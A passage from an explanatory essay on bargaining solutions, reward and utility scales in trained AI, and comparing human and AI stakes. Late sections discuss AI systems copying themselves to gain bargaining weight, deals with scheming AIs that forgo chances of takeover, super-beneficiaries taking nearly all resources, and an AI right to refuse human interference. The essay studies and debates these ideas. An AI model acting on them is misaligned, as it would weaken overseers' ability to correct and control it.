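| The linear agent could carry out a project worth 150 units to it, leaving the other nothing | 56.3 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
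| The square-root agent becomes unable to use more than 50 units | 50 | 26.8 | 33.3 |

Under relative utilitarianism, the square-root agent would want to draw attention to the linear agent's project, and the linear agent would want to conceal it. The square-root agent could also double its share by getting rid of the storage it would need for more than 50 units. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both incentives reverse.

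The Nash solution changes in the second row because it uses the project, with a probability of 25%, and otherwise splits the resource 50–50. In the third row, the square-root agent gives up only options that the solution wasn't using, so nothing changes.

The worst options matter too if the scale runs from the worst listed option to the best. Suppose someone adds a proposal to fine the linear agent 100 units and give the other agent nothing. The linear agent's range doubles to 200, so range normalization now gives the square-root agent all 100 units. Under variance normalization, if the fine has a probability of 5% and the other 95% is spread evenly over all splits, the square-root agent's share rises from 37.5 units to 63. Measuring utility from the disagreement point and excluding deals that either agent would refuse prevents this manipulation.

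Ignoring the extremes when setting the scale can make misreporting worse. A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* considers setting the 5th percentile of an agent's utilities to 0 and the 95th to 1, but suspects that this would lead to a fight over who can think of the most extreme numbers. The scale wouldn't limit the value of options outside those percentiles, so an agent could claim that its favorite option was worth a million.

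### Delegates built to have convenient utilities

An arbitrator who could see agents' true preferences would detect the square-root agent's lies. But a principal (the person or firm an agent acts for) may be able to choose what its delegate wants. A principal with square-root utility could train an AI delegate to value every unit equally. The delegate would truthfully report linear utility and get 50 units under the Nash solution. Under relative utilitarianism, the principal would prefer a delegate that values units equally up to 99 and places no value on any beyond that.

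Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyze a similar choice in markets. Users enter their costs or preferences into learning software, which then competes repeatedly with other users' software. The software pursues the goal defined by these inputs, but users can often gain by entering false ones.

In one example, two firms use such agents to decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms enter their true costs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm enters a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive, and in equilibrium both enter 2/5, produce 1/5 each, and earn only 1/50 each. In another example, misreporting leaves both users better off than reporting truthfully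 would.

These are theorems about idealized learning agents, not observations of users, and the firms compete in a market rather than divide a resource. There is some evidence that people shape how their AI delegates bargain. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes research in which people customize negotiating agents, often by writing prompts, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imas and others in which the results of delegated bargaining varied substantially between principals. But this variation could come from differences in skill or taste, so it isn't evidence that anyone strategically gives a delegate false goals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* fixes each agent's payoffs and tests how well the agent pursues them, so it doesn't address what payoffs a principal should choose.

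Experiments on delegation more generally have had mixed results. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people in some experiments bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, apparently because programming it committed them to a course of action in advance. Other work found that delegation led to more selfish behavior and even cheating.

A delegate with the wrong utility function can also make bad decisions for its principal. A delegate with linear utility would turn down a certain 49 units for a 50% chance of getting all 100, which a principal with square-root utility values at only 25 units. This harm is small if the principal uses the delegate for one negotiation and then replaces it.

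Inspection might even help a principal that does this. In Gómez's game, the agent that commits first has the advantage, and an opponent who can inspect a trained delegate has good reason to believe the commitment. If the linear principal commits first by building a risk-seeking delegate, it can limit the other side to about 25 units. If the square-root principal commits first by building a linear delegate, it can get about 50.

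### Making false reports fail

Fixing the options before the agents know who they will bargain with makes it harder to add or remove options strategically. But someone still has to draw up the list, and the agents can still lie about how much they value each option.

An arbitrator could instead restrict which utility functions agents can report. Kıbrıs suggests allowing only linear ones, which leads to the competitive division when two agents share several goods. With one good, this is the same as dividing it equally without asking for utility functions.

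If someone can read utilities off a trained model, which the next section discusses, inspecting the agents would expose a false report. But it would not expose a delegate that actually has preferences that gain from the normalization. To detect such a delegate, the arbitrator would have to know the principal's preferences, and the principal may be a person or a company that nobody can inspect in the same way.

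Another approach is to pay agents for honesty. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had 40 students make sealed offers as buyers and sellers for 50 rounds. Each had a private value for the item, and a bonus for reaching agreement made honest offers the dominant strategy. After a deal, the buyer earned their value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus their own value, so a player's own offer affected only whether a deal took place. The students kept shading their offers even though the instructions explained this.

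The bonus is also expensive. If a buyer values the item at 100 and a seller at 60, honest offers earn each of them 40, but the trade creates only 40 in total, so the other 40 has to come from outside. Software could be programmed to make honest offers more reliably than students do, but it would need the same subsidy.

Peitler's claim-and-accept game doesn't need a subsidy, because a player who exaggerates risks losing the deal. In the running example, the relative utilitarian deal is 75–25, with honest claims of 0.75 for the linear agent and 0.5 for the square-root agent. Suppose the square-root agent proposes 1–99 instead. To have its proposal tested, it must claim a total above 1.25. It can claim at most 1 for itself, so it must claim more than 0.25 for the linear agent. The linear agent can then reject the deal and take a lottery with more than a 25% chance of all 100 units, which it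 prefers to the one unit it was offered, and the square-root agent gets nothing.

Even so, the game can't produce every relative utilitarian outcome. If two agents with linear utilities divide a dollar, all splits tie under relative utilitarianism, including those that give one agent everything. Peitler proves that any game with all of these splits as equilibria must also have an equilibrium in which neither agent gets anything. His game avoids this by selecting only deals that leave everyone strictly better off than disagreement.

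A more serious limitation is that the game relies on the players knowing one another's utilities, so it doesn't help a player whom the other has deceived. Suppose the square-root agent convinces the linear agent that its utility is linear up to 99 units and then constant. The linear agent then estimates that a 75–25 split has a total value of 1.0025, less than the 1.01 from a 1–99 split, so it sees no better proposal than 1–99. If the square-root principal builds a delegate that really has these preferences, the linear agent's estimate is correct, and the delegate gets its 99 units without making a false claim.

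## Reward scales in trained AI systems

A principal can try to train a delegate to have particular preferences. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action it takes. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected total reward by that number, so the best policy stays the best. One developer might give a delivery robot 1 point per parcel and another might give it 1,000. If both find the best policy, the robots behave identically, so the size of a reward doesn't indicate how much is at stake.

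Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change what a program should do if the program controls how many steps it takes. A program that loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze should leave quickly. If someone adds 2 points to every step, it gains 1 point per step and should stay. The zero of the total reward is still arbitrary, because adding a constant to the total raises every outcome by the same amount.

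The unit of reward also matters if the training objective includes anything besides the reward. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one has a reward 1 point higher, and λ is 1. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73%, or 99.995% if rewards are ten times as large. The result depends only on the ratio of reward to λ, so a large reward may just offset a large penalty.

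### Clipping and rescaling

Reward scales cause trouble in training because learning algorithms make larger updates when rewards are larger. When DeepMind trained programs on dozens of Atari games, whose scores differ enormously, it clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping can change which actions are best. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1, so the program earns more reward for eating two pellets than for eating a ghost.

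In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative to clipping rewards. Their method tracks the mean and standard deviation of the values the network is learning to predict, and uses them to rescale those values for training. Whenever these estimates change, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Unlike clipping, this preserves differences in reward size, so in Ms. Pac-Man eating a ghost is still worth more than eating a pellet.

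Language model training now commonly applies variance normalization to prompts instead of agents. Group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 become −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01. A prompt whose answers get nearly equal rewards can therefore influence training as much as one whose rewards differ a lot.

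### Several agents or several tasks

Suppose one system controls two warehouse robots and must choose between joint actions A and B. Each robot gets a reward of 0 if they don't coordinate.

| Joint action | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Sum | Product | Sum, robot 2's reward × 10 | Product, robot 2's reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 28 | 160 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 54 | 200 |

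Maximizing the sum selects A with the original rewards and B after the change, although neither robot's ranking of A and B changes. Maximizing the product selects B in both cases. If the system can randomize, the Nash solution is to choose A one third of the time, with or without the factor of ten. A developer who adds up rewards has therefore chosen how much weight each robot gets relative to the other, perhaps without meaning to.

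The product is harder to optimize because it applies to total rewards, not to the rewards at each step. If two robots take turns at a task that gives a reward of 8 to whoever performs it, the product of their rewards is 0 at every step, but the product of their totals after two steps is 8 × 8 = 64. Standard reinforcement learning relies on rewards that add up over time. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Zimeng Fan and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximizing the expected geometric mean of several total rewards is computationally intractable, even approximately. The paper also adapts a standard algorithm, and the adapted version can still learn effective policies.

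Training one network on several tasks raises the same problem, since each task's error has its own unit. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon et al., 2022) treats each training step as a bargain between the tasks. A task's gain is the rate at which the step reduces its error, and disagreement means taking no step. The method takes the Nash step, which is in the direction with the largest product of gains. Suppose two tasks pull the network in perpendicular directions with equal force. Adding their pulls gives a step halfway between them. Multiplying the second task's error by ten turns the sum almost entirely toward the second task's direction and reduces the first task's gain from 0.71 to 0.10 per unit of step length, but the Nash step stays halfway.

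### Learning rewards from people's choices

For most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write down a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person with utility u prefers answer a to answer b with probability

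P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))/s))

where s measures how noisy the person's choices are. Solving for the utility difference gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (u(a) − u(b)) / s

A person's choices show only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise. A utility difference of 2 with noise 1 and a difference of 1 with noise 1/2 both lead the person to choose option a 88% of the time. Asking more questions would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would never separate its two parts. So choices alone can't show whether a person chooses more consistently because their choices are less noisy or because they have more at stake.

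This matters once a developer averages over people. Suppose Ann prefers answer A, Ben prefers answer B, and by some outside measure Ben would gain twice as much from B as Ann would from A.

| | True gain from preferred answer | Noise | How often they choose it | Fitted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1/4 | 98% | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |

The average true utility of B is 0.5 higher than that of A, but its average fitted utility is 1 lower, because Ann is more decisive.

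Developers more often fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. If Ann and Ben contribute equal numbers of comparisons, A is chosen in 55% of them, and its fitted reward is 0.2 higher than B's. Pooling limits the advantage of being consistent, since nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, but it also limits the influence of high stakes. If Ben stood to gain 1,000 instead of 2, the pooled reward for B would be only 0.04 higher than for A.

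One could avoid using noise as the unit by fixing each person's scale directly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for an algorithm that allocates donor hearts. Participants compared system-wide outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplants, and needed about 40 questions each. The method represents each person's preferences as weights on these outcomes, scaled so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1.

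Making the weights add up to 1 and making their squares add up to 1 are interchangeable for one person, but they give different results when several people's weights are added together. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two objectives and another cares about both equally. If each person's weights add up to 1, the group puts 75% of its weight on the first objective. If the squares add up to 1, it puts 71% there, because the second person's weights are 0.71 each instead of 0.5. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the current US policy achieves 66% of the best possible value in hindsight, and their optimized policy 95%. Both figures are measured by the group's combined utility function, so they depend on how that function weights people.

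### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the case where users disagree and developers want to maximize average utility. In its model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all users have the same noise. The parameter β is 1/s, so a larger β means more consistent choices. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best average utility even in the worst case.

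The shared β is an interpersonal comparison, because it treats users who choose equally consistently as having equal gains. Even with this assumption, pairwise choices lose information about how strongly users prefer an answer. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from a special answer and 0 from any other, while the other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The minority chooses the special answer 99% of the time, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. The special answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so it looks no better than the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08. This happens because the minority's gain is ten times the majority's but moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

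Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Consistent choosers make the problem worse, because someone who always picks the preferred answer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

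Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in direct comparisons. The name refers to Nash's equilibrium concept for games, not to his bargaining solution. RLHF can do much worse, especially when training must keep the model close to the original.

For example, suppose users mostly compare answers a and b with a popular answer c, which the original model almost never gives. One user in 40 assigns a utility of 1 to b and 0 to the others. The rest assign 1 to c, 0.2 to a and 0 to b. With β = 5, a wins 3.0% of its comparisons with c and b wins 3.1%, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. If the KL limit prevents the trained model from giving c much probability, RLHF selects b, with an average utility of 0.025, although a would give 0.195. NLHF selects a, which beats b in 71% of direct comparisons. In a similar example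 with β = 10, the average utility of a is 500 times that of b. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under such a limit.

These are worst cases, and some measured losses are much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to models that have some information about each user and can answer different groups differently. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per user and matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1, no matter how much the strength of their preferences differs.

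The algorithms were tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings, under 16 personas, of six answers to why the sky is blue. The algorithms received only simulated comparisons. The reported results are the average distortion in the worst-off group, measured against the best fixed mix for that group.

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
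| NLHF, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-off group did better with no training than with NLHF, which raised average welfare but left several groups worse off. To calculate any of these figures, Brodkey and colleagues had to use the ratings as utilities, which assumes that a point on the scale means the same to every rater.

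The theorems also assume that everyone has the same β. If Ann's noise is a quarter of Ben's, the data fit equally well with a model in which both have the same noise and Ann's utilities are four times their true size. The guarantee then applies to an average that counts Ann four times as heavily as Ben, and comparing answers would not reveal the error.

### Measuring a language model's utilities

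Researchers have applied the same technique to language models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because indifferent models often pick the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it labels.

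They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Whoever fits the model must therefore choose a zero and a unit.

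Many of the findings don't depend on the choice of utility scale. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They get this rate by finding numbers of lives to which the model assigns equal utility, and those utilities stay equal when the model's scale changes. They also find that as models become more capable, the utilities they assign to lotteries come closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that the two are equal, which fitting utilities to choices between guaranteed outcomes doesn't ensure.

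Comparisons between models need more care. Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models have more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Changing the unit of a utility scale doesn't affect cosine similarity, but moving the zero does. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, although the rankings are opposite. After subtracting 2 from every number, the similarity is −1. Mazeika and colleagues also use the correlation coefficient, which doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, to check whether a model's answers are stable across languages and phrasings. Their other measure of convergence, the standard deviation of different models' utilities for the same outcome, depends on both.

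*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a later version of the method that sets σ to 1 for every item. A utility difference of 1 then means the model chooses the higher-utility item 76% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 92%. The unit of utility is therefore the model's own choice noise, which suits a study of how coherent its preferences are. But if one model has a difference of 2 where another has 1, the first may have a preference twice as strong, or its choices may be half as noisy. If a model always chooses the same item from a pair, its choices put no upper limit on the utility difference.

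The noise in a language model's choices depends partly on a setting called the temperature. When a model answers "A" or "B", the logarithm of the odds is the difference between its internal scores for the two answers, divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles this logarithm for any given prompt, which also doubles the utility difference in a Bradley–Terry fit. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the means fitted at different temperatures, but the correlations would be just as high if all the means had doubled.

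### What would make two models comparable

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate preferences from noise by stipulating a scale. They infer the weights models place on money, equality and the environment from their play in three games, and require the sizes of these weights to add up to 1. This lets them estimate decision precision separately from the overall scale, which "would otherwise be confounded with decision precision".

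The constraint determines how a model's concerns compare with one another, but it makes comparisons between models depend on how many concerns each one has. One token adds 0.1 to the utility of a model that values only its own earnings, but 0.05 to the utility of a model that values its earnings and the environment equally. The second model counts as gaining half as much because it also values something else, even though it may value the token just as highly.

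Setting a zero point on a utility scale doesn't set its unit. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that a study by Ren and others, published the same year, locates a zero point on a model's utility scale, so that outcomes can count as good or bad for the model. If the zero means the same thing for two models, an outcome could be called good for the first and bad for the second, but it would still be unclear whether the first gains more than the second loses.

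Caradonna and Raines require a common unit, some change that adds the same amount to both utilities. For two models, this could be a payment in money or computing time that each values linearly, if such a good exists. Another candidate is effort, measured by how much better a model works when an outcome it prefers depends on its success. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models do work better under this condition. Models competed to produce the best piece of work, knowing that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Their fitted utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 combinations of model and subject area, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. A model's choices between outcomes may therefore be weak evidence of what it would give up for them.

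If fitted utilities are treated as comparable, changing a model's temperature can change the agreement. Suppose the linear and square-root agents from the earlier example are language models, and a fit in units of choice noise gives them utilities of x and 10√y. If someone lowers the square-root model's temperature until it has a tenth of its original choice noise, the fit gives 100√y. The utilitarian solution then gives that model all 100 units instead of 25, while the Nash solution stays the same.

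## Comparing the stakes of humans and AI systems

Observing a language model's choices is not enough to tell whether it gains more from a deal than another model does. When the other party is a person, it is also unclear whether the model has the kind of stake that people have. "More at stake" can mean at least three things, and it is easier for software than for people to have more at stake in one sense but not in the others.

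### Three meanings of "more at stake"

Suppose a power cut leaves a building with enough electricity for only one use overnight, and three parties compete for it. Mara needs it for a device that relieves severe pain. A cleanup program's only goal is to finish tonight's job. A trading program's goal is to keep trading, and its owner has given it a budget of $10,000. For now, assume that neither program feels anything.

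| Party | Share of its utility range that depends on tonight | Most it would pay | Welfare at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1% | $200 | a night of severe pain |
| Cleanup program | 100% | $5 | none |
| Trading program | 2% | $5,000 | none |

Each of the three measures puts a different party first. Range normalization over everything that might happen to each party compares its preference for the electricity with its other preferences, and gives the electricity to the cleanup program. An auction measures willingness to give up resources, and gives it to the trading program. A rule that compares welfare gives it to Mara. Without payments, the Nash solution gives each of them a one-in-three chance of getting it.

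For people, the three measures often agree. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo imagine a doctor who can treat either Bob, who has a severed artery, or Jeff, who has a papercut. If Bob rates his pain 10 out of 10 and Jeff rates his 1, or if they have equal resources and Bob would pay $100 for relief while Jeff would pay only $1, the doctor has some evidence that Bob is suffering more. A developer can break this connection between ratings or payments and suffering by giving a program a single goal or a large budget.

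### Why the usual evidence is weak for AI systems

The doctor's evidence is useful because Bob and Jeff have similar bodies and behave similarly when hurt. Fischer and Sebo explain that comparisons between species rely on looser similarities. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be has a welfare of −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off has −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. These ranges are hard to justify because researchers can't observe them directly and have to use proxies, such as how much information an animal's brain can process.

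*Welfare comparisons within and across species* (Browning, 2023) describes the problem as underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit several conclusions. If a stress measure is twice as high in one animal as in another, the first may be suffering more, or its body may react more strongly to the same suffering. Choice data from language models are similarly ambiguous, because consistent choices can come from strong preferences or from low noise.

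Because animals share an evolutionary history, researchers have some reason to expect a proxy for welfare to work similarly across species. Fischer and Sebo point out that an AI system's welfare states, if it has any, might have different origins, structures and functions. The same amount of information processing might then correspond to much more welfare in an AI system than in an animal, or to none. A language model's statements about its own welfare are also weak evidence, because the model learned to describe pain from text written by people. An observer cannot easily form Harsanyi's extended preferences about being an AI system, since it is unclear whether being one is like anything.

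Fischer and Sebo still think such comparisons may be tractable. They argue that people once doubted comparisons between humans, and later between species, but researchers found methods good enough for some purposes. Unlike ants, future AI systems might also give testimony that people have reason to trust. The past successes are limited evidence, because the earlier methods relied on biological similarities that AI systems lack. But Fischer and Sebo claim only that the problem is important enough to work on even if success is unlikely.

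They add that some decisions need very little precision. Knowing whether each party gains or loses from a deal is enough to find the deals that benefit everyone, but an arbitrator needs more information to choose among those deals by comparing gains.

The forum post *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* takes the intermediate position that comparisons are tight between minds that work similarly and looser, or unbounded, between minds that work differently. In the running example, suppose an arbitrator can say only that one point of √y is worth between 9 and 11 points of x. The utilitarian solution then gives the square-root agent between 20 and 30 units. With bounds of 5 and 15, the agent gets between 6 and 56 units, and with no bounds every split is possible.

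### Who has stakes at all

Theories of welfare may agree about many of the lives people actually live but diverge sharply on unusual ones, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*. AI systems are unusual enough for the choice of theory to matter. In the power cut, that choice determines whether Mara is the only party with anything at stake.

On one view, a system that has no experiences has nothing at stake, because nothing can be good or bad for it. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Supporters of the majority view, that welfare requires experience, argued that the two go together in animals and that only experiences are good or bad in themselves.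 But many respondents gave no reasons, and some said they had hardly thought about the matter. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

Others hold that preferences or agency are enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning, could have wellbeing without being conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends a related claim about moral standing, and stipulates that the systems it discusses have no experiences. If this view is right, the two programs may have stakes too, but their stakes need not be as large as Mara's. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) object that normalizations giving every agent an equal say might count a digital thermostat as much as a psychologically complex mind.

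The remaining position is to assign weights under uncertainty. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes recent work of this kind. Among the work it covers, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long and others, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and books and papers by Birch, Sebo and Long argue for precautions.

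The probability that a system matters doesn't determine its weight, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trading program has welfare. If its gain from the electricity would then equal Mara's, its expected gain is 0.1 times hers. If its gain would then be 1,000 times hers, its expected gain is 100 times hers. Comparing expected gains would give the electricity to Mara in the first case and to the program in the second, even though the probability is 10% in both.

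When the comparison is uncertain, the result also depends again on the choice of unit. Suppose the program's gain is equally likely to be a tenth of Mara's or ten times hers. The program's expected gain is then (0.1 + 10)/2 = 5.05 in units of Mara's gain, so the program should get the electricity. But if the program's gain is the unit, Mara's expected gain is also 5.05, so she should get it. Philosophers call this a two envelopes problem. One response is to use the human unit because people know their own experiences directly, but an AI system with experiences could make the same argument for using its own.

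### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give the monster everything.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make this a practical problem. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, cost little to keep alive, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Some of these possibilities don't require comparing the intensity of experiences. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each human month. Concluding that the energy would do 120 times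 as much good for the digital minds still depends on treating a month of one life as worth as much as a month of the other.

Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious about superhumanly strong preferences, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no common unit. In the 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad asked experts to assume that the first digital mind is created by 2040. The experts' median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times human welfare capacity would account for 7.5% of digital welfare ten years later, though some questioned whether "1,000 times" meant anything in this context.

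Suppose a person and a digital mind are dividing 100 units of a resource. The person gains one point of welfare from each unit, and the digital mind gains 1,000.

| Rule | Person's units | Digital mind's units |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 100 |
| Egalitarian | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 |

As in the medicine example, the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions respond to the difference in opposite ways. The utility monster is therefore a problem for rules that add up welfare, but some rules that compare welfare avoid it.

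Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. That requires human utility to level off very quickly. With utility ln(1 + y), 0.01% of the resources provides 90% of the attainable utility only if the total is about 10⁴⁰ units. With a trillion units, it provides 67%.

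They think such an arrangement is harder to maintain once digital minds outnumber people. One of their suggestions is to create digital minds that want to preserve it, though they acknowledge that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may itself be objectionable.

### Copies as parties

Although the Nash solution ignores differences in welfare, it does depend on the number of parties. Suppose a person and an AI system both have linear utility, and the AI splits into k copies. If each copy wants units for itself and counts as a separate party, the Nash solution maximizes

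x · y₁ · y₂ · … · yₖ

where x is the person's amount and y₁ to yₖ are the copies' amounts. The product is largest when everyone gets the same, so the person gets 100/(k + 1) units. That is 50 units with one copy, 10 with nine and 1 with 99. A rule that doesn't compare units of utility can therefore still give the AI side nearly everything.

The copies may instead share one goal, so that each copy's utility is the total that all of them receive. The table shows how many units the person gets when there are at least two copies.

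| Rule | Each copy wants units for itself | All copies share one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100/(k + 1) | 100/(k + 1) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 100/(k + 1) | 50 |
| Relative utilitarian | all splits tie | 0 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution resists this kind of splitting when the copies share a goal, as in Treutlein's example of players with the same goals.

Counting every copy as a party makes the most sense if each could block the agreement on its own. Copies that always decide alike have only one veto between them. If the person needs help from only one of nine interchangeable copies, competition among them can weaken the copies' bargaining position. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves the corresponding result for humans. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had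 without an agreement.

An arbitrator can instead fix each side's total weight. Raising each of the k copies' gains to the power 1/k before multiplying gives the person 50 units however many copies there are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, under which people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates. They defend such limits by arguing that people would accept them for humans who could copy themselves at will. But a million copies, each with a life of its own, would then each count for a millionth of a person. Fixing the total weight removes the strategic reason to make copies, but the arbitrator must also judge that these lives don't add to the AI side's claim.

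Bargaining can also start from what each party already owns. If the person owns 60 units and the AI owns 40, the person keeps those 60 units even if the AI is split into nine copies. The number of parties still affects how they divide any gains from cooperation. If cooperation produces 20 extra units and requires everyone's consent, the Nash solution gives the person a total of 70 units when there is one copy and 62 when there are nine. This method also accepts the existing distribution of property, so an AI system that is itself someone's property starts with nothing.

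Whatever method we use, we have to decide whether a large population of minds that are cheap to run has a large claim on resources. For example, Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for both humans and digital minds. If everyone receives the same amount, rapid copying could push it below what a human needs to live. If the government spends the money where it buys the most life, it might fund a year for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

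### Contracts and bargaining proposals

Several proposals let humans and AI systems reach agreements without settling whose interests matter more. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people don't want, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. They propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. Neither side has to know how much the other benefits, because each can refuse a contract that would make it worse off. They base these rights on human safety rather than AI welfare.

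*Making deals with early schemers* describes deals that work the same way. The most people should pay depends on how much the AI can reduce the risk from later systems, and on whether another AI would help for less. The AI should refuse any offer worth less than what it expects to get without a deal. The price falls between these limits. A foundation would hold the payment and represent the AI's interests.

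*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers how to compensate an AI that helps without negotiating first. A developer could offer a fixed reward for results, such as letting the AI direct $1 billion of spending if it provides convincing evidence that it is misaligned. It could also promise enough compensation that the AI doesn't regret helping. This "no regret" rule compares outcomes only for the same AI, but the notes call it unfair because the compensation depends on the AI's preferences. If two AIs with linear utility give the same help, but one gives up a 2% chance of taking over and the other a 1% chance, the first must receive twice as much. Each AI also has a reason to exaggerate what it gave up.

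*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems need a right to refuse interference from people, as a person can refuse to let others manipulate their brain. Such a right does not assign weights to the parties' utilities, but it can change the agreement by improving the AI's position if talks fail. Suppose a person and an AI with linear utility divide 100 units under the Nash solution. If neither receives anything without a deal, each gets 50. If the right guarantees the AI 20 units without a deal, the person's share falls to 40.

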